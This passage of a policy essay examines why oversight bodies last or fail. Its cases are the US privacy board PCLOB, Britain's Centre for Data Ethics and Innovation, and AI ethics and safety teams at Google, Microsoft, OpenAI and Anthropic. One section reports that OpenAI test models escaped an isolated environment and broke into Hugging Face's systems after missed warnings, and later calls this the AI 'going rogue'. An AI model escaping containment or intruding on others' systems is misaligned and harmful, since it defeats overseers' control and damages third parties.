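The number of FBI searches for Americans' information had also changed between the two reports, falling from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. A reviewer could reasonably have worried less about overuse in 2026 than in 2023. But the drop doesn't settle whether a judge should approve the searches, which was the earlier majority's main question. The board had no Democrats left, so nobody on it could publish a dissent.

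The staff can still criticise the agencies they review. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page describes a report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. The report credits the bureau's effort but concludes that the process lacks rigour and has little effect on where resources go. PCLOB has therefore kept its access to information and some of its critical work, but it has lost the disagreement among members that the party limit was supposed to guarantee.

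Companies that send personal data from the European Union to the United States also rely on PCLOB, because an executive order gives it a role in checking the privacy safeguards that allow those transfers. In July 2026 Williams met the European commissioner responsible for justice to discuss that work. Greasley and Hanretty's argument about credible commitments implies that such reliance makes a body harder to abolish. It may have helped keep PCLOB open, but it did not prevent the removal of the members who made it independent.

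### The fight over removal

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) declared that both were still members and that the president could remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Bloomberg Law's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025) reported that the firings were "null and void" but that the injunction did not bind the president personally. In July the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals (2025) suspended the ruling while it considered the government's appeal.

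The first issue in the case is whether the 2007 law limited the president's power to remove members. The 2004 law had stated that members served at the president's pleasure. The 2007 law dropped that phrase but did not say that the president needed a reason to dismiss anyone. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that Congress had intended to restrict removal. According to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025), the Justice Department argued that the statute contains no clear protection and that it was implausible that Congress had created one when it rewrote the law. An explicit sentence about removal in the 2007 law would have avoided this part of the dispute.

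If the statute protects the members, the courts must also decide whether the Constitution allows that protection. In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

The leading precedent had been *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress limit the president's power to remove the trade commissioners because their work resembled that of a court or legislature. The Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be able to remove those who don't. The dissenters replied that the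 Constitution has no general provision on removal and that the historical record is much less settled than the majority claimed.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, citing the bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls this a narrow ruling that the administration had not given a governor the chance to argue her case. The decision is unlikely to help a small oversight body, which has no comparable history.

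*Slaughter* leaves PCLOB's position unclear. The court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for instance by issuing rules or bringing lawsuits. PCLOB does neither. It reviews other government agencies and gives advice, which is a good argument for treating it differently. But PCLOB is part of the executive branch, and the court declined to define the limits of executive power. The D.C. Circuit could avoid the problem by deciding that the 2007 law never protected PCLOB's members from removal.

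The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the dismissed members. Four days later, a D.C. Circuit panel heard arguments about removals at two little-known boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The Supreme Court had declined in October to hear a similar case about the National Labor Relations Board (Law360, *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*), so lower courts will have to work out much of what *Slaughter* means.

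Even a court victory would no longer give the board a quorum. Felten's term ended in January 2025, and the law let him stay for at most one more year while he waited for a successor. That year ran out during the appeal. LeBlanc could return because his term lasts until January 2028, but he and Williams would be only two members, and a quorum requires three.

### Protecting money and members

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* with quorum rules. If an agency can't act without a minimum number of members, the Senate can block it by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. That might restrain a president who wants to use a powerful regulator, but the same rule can backfire for a watchdog, as PCLOB shows. A president who wants less scrutiny can stop the board from working by dismissing members or leaving seats empty until it lacks a quorum.

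PCLOB's 2024 policy solves that problem by letting the remaining members and staff continue working, but it also lets the president decide whose views the agency represents by choosing which members to keep. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring members from both parties to approve any report issued in the board's name, while allowing staff to publish their factual findings separately, though it still could not make a president nominate anyone.

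Congress could also house the oversight body itself, as it did with OTA. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's statement in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. A president could not dismiss the head of an AI office that legislators appointed and that only advised them. But such an office would need money from Congress every year, and the 1972 act did not secure OTA's funding. Statutes protected the legal existence of these two bodies but not their money or members, and the proposed law for the American AI testing centre would have the same limits.

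## Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a small unit inside a government department, advised on the ethical use of data and AI. It started in November 2018, and few national governments have had anything closer to an AI ethics unit. Ministers promised it a statute like those that created the two American bodies, but it never got one. It lost its board and later its name, and by January 2025 it no longer existed as a separate unit. However, every government department now has to follow a rule that grew out of its work.

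### The statute that never came

The government announced the centre in its autumn 2017 Budget, calling it a "world-first advisory body", according to CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. In 2018, the government promised £9 million to create the centre, according to the marketing trade association DMA.

In a June 2018 consultation, the UK government said it would seek to put the centre on a statutory footing "as soon as possible" and called this critical to the centre's independence. According to a copy of the debate on Streetguide, the minister Margot James told the House of Commons that the centre would be "totally independent of the Government in due course".

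Until then it would belong to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) lists three tasks: finding gaps in the rules on data and AI, setting out good practice, and advising ministers on what to change. A board of outside experts led the centre, and the department's civil servants staffed it. The chair had to agree each year's work with the secretary of state. In return, the government promised to respond to the centre's main recommendations within six months and to lay the centre's annual report before Parliament.

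DCMS postponed the legislation because it wanted to see which functions proved useful before fixing them in law. Most consultation respondents who commented on the point agreed. The delay was sensible in one way, since a badly designed statute is hard to correct, but it also meant ministers would decide on the centre's independence after seeing its advice.

The first chair, Roger Taylor, worked two or three days a week. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), he said the centre had £2.5 million for the next twelve months and that he hoped to address the legislation early in 2020. He did not think a statute would make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway, but he added that an independent adviser ought to have its independence secured in law. He acknowledged that without this, the board's independence depended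 on how its members behaved. Their behaviour could protect the centre only for as long as ministers kept them on the board.

By July 2020 ministers had stopped repeating the promise to make the centre a statutory body. When an MP asked whether this was still government policy, the minister John Whittingdale replied that the government was considering what the centre's functions should be, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2020). The Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official ethics adviser, had urged ministers that year to clarify the centre's purpose and then make it independent by law. DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), published in May, did not settle the question. That month the centre's director told the board to expect "a closer relationship with DCMS", according to minutes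 from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

Whittingdale dropped the plan on 10 September 2021, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). He called the centre's existing status "adequate" and said it would no longer report to Parliament separately from its department. Its main job would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy", with a partly new advisory board. The centre kept its name and staff, but its mission changed. Its founders had wanted it to be able to tell ministers they were wrong, and it was now supposed to help carry out government policies.

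### What the government did with its advice

The centre's best-known work was a review of bias in algorithmic decision-making in recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The centre's *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019) scheduled the review for March 2020, and it came out that November.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's review of algorithmic bias found clear evidence that algorithms can produce biased decisions, but much less evidence on whether they are more biased than the people they replace. *An overview of the CDEI's review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) highlights three recommendations. Organisations should use data to look for bias in their own decisions. The government should explain how equality law applies to algorithms. Every public body that uses an algorithm affecting significant decisions about individuals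 should have to disclose it.

One of the review's three independent advisers wrote in IFOW's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020) that the review did not go far enough. The adviser blamed the terms of reference for relying on the word "bias", which suggests individual prejudice more than inherited inequality.

The government replied in July 2021, about five weeks after the six-month deadline. Its reply to a second review, on how companies target people online, came in the same letter and was almost a year late. The pandemic explains some of the delay, but the deadline was only a government promise, and the centre could not enforce it.

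Ministers praised the centre generously. In the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), Oliver Dowden wrote that the targeting review had significantly informed policy on online safety. In support, the letter lists policies in areas the review had covered, including a draft Online Safety Bill. The list is weak evidence of influence, because the government was already working on online safety when the review began and the letter does not identify anything the centre's advice changed.

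On bias, the UK government's *Appendix A* (2021) reports that the equality regulator was preparing guidance and that the education department had commissioned the centre to write guidance for councils using data analytics in children's social care. The government did not accept a duty to disclose algorithms, but it agreed to test ways of making their use more transparent.

### The transparency standard

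The tests led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for public bodies to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The centre developed it with the government's central digital office. They published the first version in November 2021 and tried it out with public bodies in 2022, producing six reports, according to OECD OPSI, a unit that tracks innovation in government.

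The standard was voluntary, and departments mostly didn't use it. In February 2024 the government made it mandatory for them, more than three years after the centre had recommended a compulsory system. The government didn't define who must publish, and about what, until that December, in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

The rule applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. A model that scores people's eligibility for benefits would need a record, as would a chatbot on a government website, but an AI assistant that a civil servant uses to summarise meetings would not. Departments may leave out anything they could withhold under freedom of information law, for example for national security reasons. Under the policy, they should not apply the exemption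 for commercial secrets too broadly, and they should make the publication requirement clear when they invite companies to bid.

The duty covers departments and public bodies that provide services or regularly deal with the public. The rest of the public sector is only encouraged to follow the standard. The bias review had recommended a duty on all public bodies, but policing and local government, two of the four sectors it studied, still have none.

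Publication picked up once the scope was clear. Only 33 records existed in January 2025, according to a parliamentary committee's figures in LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The article also says the government met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool it had identified in departments by March 2025. The target excluded the departments' associated public bodies and any tools that had not been identified.

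The duty to publish a record is weakly enforced, because it rests on government policy that sets no penalty for a department that ignores it. However, *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (PublicTechnology, February 2025) reported that publishing a record had become a condition of complying with the rules on departments' technology spending, which gives the officials who check that spending a reason to ask for one. A tool needs a record only when it reaches the pilot stage, and by then the department may already have bought it. The department also only has to describe the tool, and nobody has to agree that it is fair.

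### The end of the board and the unit

The centre moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023. That September its advisory board closed without a public announcement, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the interim chair, said nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand. The department replied that the members had fixed terms and that it would now consult a wider group of experts.

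The replacement was weaker than the board, which had published minutes of its meetings and whose members could raise whatever worried them. An expert officials call in for a particular project answers the questions those officials choose to ask.

The centre kept its staff, with the equivalent of 29.9 full-time employees in March 2023, according to Parallel Parliament, and about 33 a year later. In February 2024 the department renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and also stopped using the name of the Office for AI, another policy team, UKAuthority reported. The unit said its new name reflected its work on tools to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Ministers said its remit had not changed.

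In January 2025, six months after Labour took office, the department split up the unit. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), staff working on the public sector, including the transparency standard, joined the Government Digital Service. Those developing ways to check AI products went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and those researching public attitudes joined a team on digital inclusion. The notice also included a commitment to set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel at the Government Digital Service.

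The minister Ian Murray later gave conflicting accounts of those moves. He confirmed them on 20 October 2025 in Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025). The next day, in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), he wrote that there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the Government Digital Service. The first answer is more believable, because the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* says that the teams behind the standard now work there. Murray also gave no number when an MP asked how many people were still doing the unit's work.

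### Watchdog, policy team or casualty of frontier AI

The Record portrays the centre as a body that might have held the public sector to account for its algorithms but never got the chance. The label "failed watchdog" is unfair if taken literally, because the 2018 plans ruled out making the centre a regulator and Taylor told MPs that its only power was to advise. But a former senior official told The Record that people at the centre had assumed it would leave government or be established in law. Ministers abandoned that plan, so an independent version was never tried.

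The government describes the unit as a policy team that it successfully absorbed. That description fits the work on the transparency standard well, since departments published most of their records after the unit had closed, but it doesn't fit the independent advice. Taylor had promised MPs that the board would say publicly if the government ignored its recommendations, and none of the three teams that took over the unit's work had that job.

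The third explanation is that ministers lost interest in data ethics once they became interested in frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to a Frontier AI Taskforce, which has since become the AI Security Institute. According to the minutes of the board's last meeting (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023), members were concerned that the taskforce and a planned AI summit were straining the team behind the transparency standard. They also asked how the department would keep supporting the centre "amidst competing priorities on AI".

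This is good evidence that frontier AI was drawing attention away from the centre in its last years, and that shift may be why ministers let the board lapse. But it cannot have been the main cause, because ministers were already noncommittal about the statute in July 2020 and abandoned it in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

Turnover among ministers fits the dates better. The former official said the centre had lost its clear purpose by the time it had its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, who "weren't invested in what we were doing". Until 2024 all the ministers came from the party that had founded the centre, but the pattern James and colleagues found in Britain depended on a change of minister, not of party.

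### The seven features

The centre was weak on nearly every feature that might have protected it, and it was an advisory body, the kind governments abolish most readily.

| Feature | What the centre had | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A ministerial decision and no statute | Weak |
| Budget line | Money from its host department | Weak |
| Leaders | A board on fixed terms that ministers could decline to renew | Weak |
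| Function | Advice, and from 2021 help in carrying out policy | Weak |
| Outside supporters | Goodwill from charities, companies and an official ethics committee, but nobody who depended on it | Moderate |
| Access | No right to inspect systems or demand information | Weak |
| Approval steps | None until February 2025, when the standard entered the spending rules | Weak |

The spending rule came a month after the unit closed. If the rule had existed in 2021, departments would have needed the centre's help to get their projects approved, which would have given ministers a practical reason to keep the centre.

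## Ethics and safety bodies at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

The British centre lasted more than six years before it was broken up. Google closed an AI ethics council nine days after announcing it, and many other company ethics and safety teams have also been short-lived. But some company bodies have stronger powers than the British centre did. A committee at OpenAI can stop the release of a model, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

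### Google's nine-day council

Google published AI principles in June 2018. The following March it chose eight outsiders for its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to discuss the hardest questions those principles raised, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Kent Walker, a senior executive, announced the council on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and William Burns, a former American deputy secretary of state.

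The council would meet four times during 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. MIT Technology Review reported that the members would also write reports with feedback on the company's AI projects. The announcement gave them no right to inspect a product, demand an answer or delay a launch. Google had picked the members and set their term, and it could disband the council at any time.

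Two of the appointments were controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone images. Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, drew far more anger. According to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019), Acquisti announced four days after the launch that he had declined the invitation, and employees started a petition against James the next day.

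Nearly 2,500 employees signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, which describes an outcry over James's views on LGBTQ people, immigrants and the environment. On 4 April, Google added a note to its announcement saying it was ending the council, which could not function as the company had wanted "in the current environment".

Employees objected to the council's membership, not its limited powers, so a stronger mandate would probably not have saved it. A rule about membership might have helped. A president who appoints an opponent to the US privacy board is following a statute that limits how many members can come from one party. No rule required Google to include a conservative, so the company had to defend the choice on its own. The council was also easy to give up because no product decision depended on its opinion.

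### What Microsoft closed and what it kept

Microsoft closed one of its responsible AI teams and kept another. Because both belonged to the same company, comparing them makes it easier to see what else might have affected whether a team lasted.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had about 30 employees at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. On 6 March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs across the company, Microsoft told the remaining employees that it was eliminating the team.

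John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, had explained the earlier cut in a recorded meeting. He said that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused because the pressure would stay the same. He also said that the team was not going away and that its work would move into the product teams, but Microsoft eliminated the team five months later.

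Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in its central office. This may well be true. A specialist inside a product team can spot problems earlier than one in a separate department, but also works for the managers who want to ship the product. One former employee told Platformer that people would read the central office's principles and not know how to apply them.

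A memo the team wrote in 2022 shows how little power it had. Microsoft was preparing Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace where they could sell their work.

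Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing either. The company said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be accurate, since Microsoft may have made other changes. The team could make suggestions, but others decided whether to follow them.

The surviving body, the Office of Responsible AI, writes the rules and takes part in approving products. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, explains that teams must notify the office about any "sensitive use", meaning one that could significantly affect people's opportunities in life, physical safety or human rights. Software that helps a bank decide who gets a loan would probably qualify. After notifying the office, the product team must go through additional review.

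The office also keeps a list of restricted uses, which are subject to specific limits on development or deployment. As part of an impact assessment, product teams separately identify "unsupported" uses, which are foreseeable customer uses that Microsoft did not design or test the system for. Microsoft can then advise customers against them.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. That is more than 55 reviews a week in total, so many must have been fairly routine. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes reviews of every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and of every release in Microsoft's own Phi family.

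The number of reviews measures the office's workload, not how often a review changed anything. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy some AI applications. Such refusals would be better evidence of influence, but the claim comes from Microsoft, whose own process is being judged.

The office's position still helps explain why it lasted. If Microsoft closed it, teams on hundreds of projects a year would have nowhere to send a notification that company rules require. Executives would have to change the rules or give the job to somebody else. When they closed the Ethics and Society team, product teams lost a source of help but could still launch their products.

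### OpenAI's dissolved teams

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in mid-2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led it. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power. Researchers need computing power to train and test models, and it is one of OpenAI's largest costs, so the promise was the closest thing the team had to a budget.

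OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently got much less computing power than the company had promised. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, at most a tenth of the promised amount, and some of that was on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

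Lawfare concludes that the best explanation is that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The shortage of computing power partly supports this, but the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that the team could not continue without the two people who had created it. Both could be true. A company that valued the work could have found new leaders, and a contract would have obliged it to supply the computing power. OpenAI had only promised the computing power in an announcement, so nobody outside the company could enforce the promise or check whether the company was keeping it.

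OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left the company. In September 2024, OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team to promote the company's mission among its employees and the public. It closed that team in February 2026.

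*OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, adds a fourth team, Preparedness, which assessed whether new models could cause severe harm. OpenAI dissolved it in 2026, shortly before a serious security incident. The page says in one place that OpenAI dissolved all four teams after its October 2025 restructuring, but two of them ended in 2024.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year and its Mission Alignment team about a year and a half. In Carpenter and Lewis's study, American agencies ran the highest risk of abolition at about five years old, but company executives can reorganise several times in that period. Closing a team may matter less in a company than in government, because staff can move to another team and continue similar work. But each move breaks up a group whose leader could object in public when the company ignored the group.

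### The committee that two states protect

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has outlasted all four teams. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit passed a resolution on 15 September 2024 giving the committee authority to oversee the safe development and release of the organisation's models. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware now support that authority.

The attorneys general could insist on terms because OpenAI began as a charity. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, and that OpenAI's stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI wanted to move its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings,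 reviewed the plan for a year before agreeing not to object.

The restructuring could easily have left the committee without power over the new company. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee stays part of the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the attorney general that contract and any important changes to it. The committee already had the power to halt a release before the agreements, but its contractual approval right depends on them.

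Other terms are meant to keep the committee independent and informed. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive all the safety information its directors receive. When those directors decide a safety question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Senior executives meet the California attorney general's office every quarter.

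Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if necessary. Few company committees have anyone outside the company who could credibly make that threat. Her successors might be less interested, though, and so might future attorneys general in California.

The committee has used some of its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before a final review, and that the company had never pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain. The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they were unwilling to give.

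In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company had missed several warnings. On 27 June, employees connected some suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

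The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have stepped in. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anybody had told the committee about the earlier problems. Relying on others for this information is a serious weakness for a committee of part-time directors with no known staff of their own. They can veto a release because it comes to them for review, but they may hear about a dangerous experiment only after it goes wrong.

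The agreement with California offers a partial remedy. The company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. The nonprofit can therefore demand more staff for the committee. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the eleven people on the nonprofit's board also sit on the company's board, so most of them would be demanding staff from a company they also run.

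On 9 September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee and became the second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding one. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment gave the committee a technical expert willing to criticise the company in public, but an expert member cannot replace full-time investigators.

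### A resignation and the company's reply

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, announced in early October 2026 that he had quit. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this approach was becoming too dangerous as its models grew more capable. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

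Robinson praised his former colleagues' intelligence and effort, and blamed the way the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of Astra, a model that had failed the company's own safety tests.

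The cancelled launch is the stronger part of OpenAI's defence, because the company gave something up. It suggests that pre-release checks can work even when much else is going wrong. But it doesn't resolve Robinson's complaint about what happens earlier, while OpenAI is still building and testing a model. Most of the improvements the spokesperson listed concern that stage, but executives control them and could reverse them. The company did not announce a new unit with the authority to slow the work down.

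### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave an outside group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect directors to its board. Those directors can replace the chief executive or change the company's plans if they think it has put profit ahead of safety. The trust itself does not test models or review products.

The trust's position became more important when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, the first public step towards selling its shares on the stock market. A company with public shareholders usually faces more pressure to increase profits, and those shareholders can normally vote out directors who resist.

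Anthropic's plan leaves public shareholders with almost no control. It has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else put to a shareholder vote, a single special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company they own, so they can outvote an investor who has bought every share on the market.

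Each founder has promised to give away 80 percent of their equity and can do so without giving up that vote. The founders' control ends if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's right to elect directors has no end date.

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss edition of a Wall Street Journal report, states that the trust has four of the seven board seats and can stop some company decisions. A single vacancy can remove that majority. In early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three trust directors and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. The American privacy board also lost its power through vacancies, but the trust can fill its vacant seat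 itself.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Anthropic's executives can't let the trust lapse as British ministers did with their advisory board. Trustees may not hold the company's shares directly, which removes one obvious reason to care about the share price. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports the appointment, made days before the filing, and expects the stock market listing to put more pressure on the trust.

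The trust's power can be amended, but as loops reads the company's charter from before the flotation, other shareholders could not simply override the trust. Converting its special share into ordinary stock would require the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. Any other way of removing its power would have to be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. If that rule still applies, and if the founders' special share counts in the vote, the other shareholders could never reach a supermajority without the founders. The founders could then block any such change for as long as they wanted to keep the trust, but they would need other shareholders' support to weaken it.

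*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that Anthropic's trust structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but also leaves major decisions about AI to a small group. Both points seem right. The trust can defend safety work against shareholders, but it can protect a safety team from Anthropic's managers only indirectly, by electing directors who care about that team.

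### Which bodies lasted

| Body | Main task or power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | Advice | Ended after nine days, April 2019 |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society | Helping designers apply principles | Ended March 2023 |
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Writing rules, reviewing sensitive uses | Active |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | Research | Ended May 2024 |
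| OpenAI's AGI Readiness | Advice | Ended October 2024 |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment | Promoting the mission | Ended February 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness | Assessing models for severe risks | Ended 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Active |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors | Active |

The three bodies that have lasted all have a formal role in decisions the company has to make. Microsoft's product teams have to notify its office, OpenAI's new models have to pass its committee's review, and Anthropic's trust elects members of the company's board. Most of the bodies that ended offered research, advice or help that managers could do without.

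Nine bodies are too few to prove much, especially since journalists are more likely to write about a team that closes than one that carries on. OpenAI's committee is also only two years old. And a company may give formal powers to the bodies it already intends to keep, so the powers may reflect its commitment more than they help the bodies survive.

OpenAI's Preparedness team does not fit the pattern well, because its assessments fed into decisions about releases. But when OpenAI dissolved the team, it kept the Preparedness Framework, its written policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, so somebody still has to make the assessments. Requiring a task can preserve the work without preserving the team that did it, much as Public Health England's statutory duties continued after the agency was dissolved.

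Support from employees has not been enough to save a team either. Microsoft's staff could not change Montgomery's mind, although Google's brought down a council they distrusted. In 2020, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models, although the company maintained that she had resigned. The uproar damaged Google's reputation, and several other leaders of her department left, which weakened the group they had wanted to defend.

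### The White House Accord

The US government has asked several companies to maintain safety teams. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for some of the commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

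The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft is missing, so the dates do nothing for its Office of Responsible AI.

The accord would make it more embarrassing for one of the six to have no safety team, but it would do much less to protect any particular team. OpenAI could have dissolved Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment under such a commitment and pointed each time to the safety teams it still had. The standards due in January would protect a team only if they covered its staff, access to models and authority, and required the company to explain any cuts.

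The auditors could make more difference. An outside auditor who returned every year would notice if a team shrank from 30 people to seven, as one at Microsoft did. The public learned of that cut only because employees talked to a journalist. But auditors can help a team only if they have to examine its staffing and somebody other than the company's management sees the results.

Voluntary commitments can also acquire some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. On 14 October it demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A company that publicly promised to maintain a safety team and then removed its staff might have to explain this to the commission, though it is far from certain that this would count as deceiving consumers.

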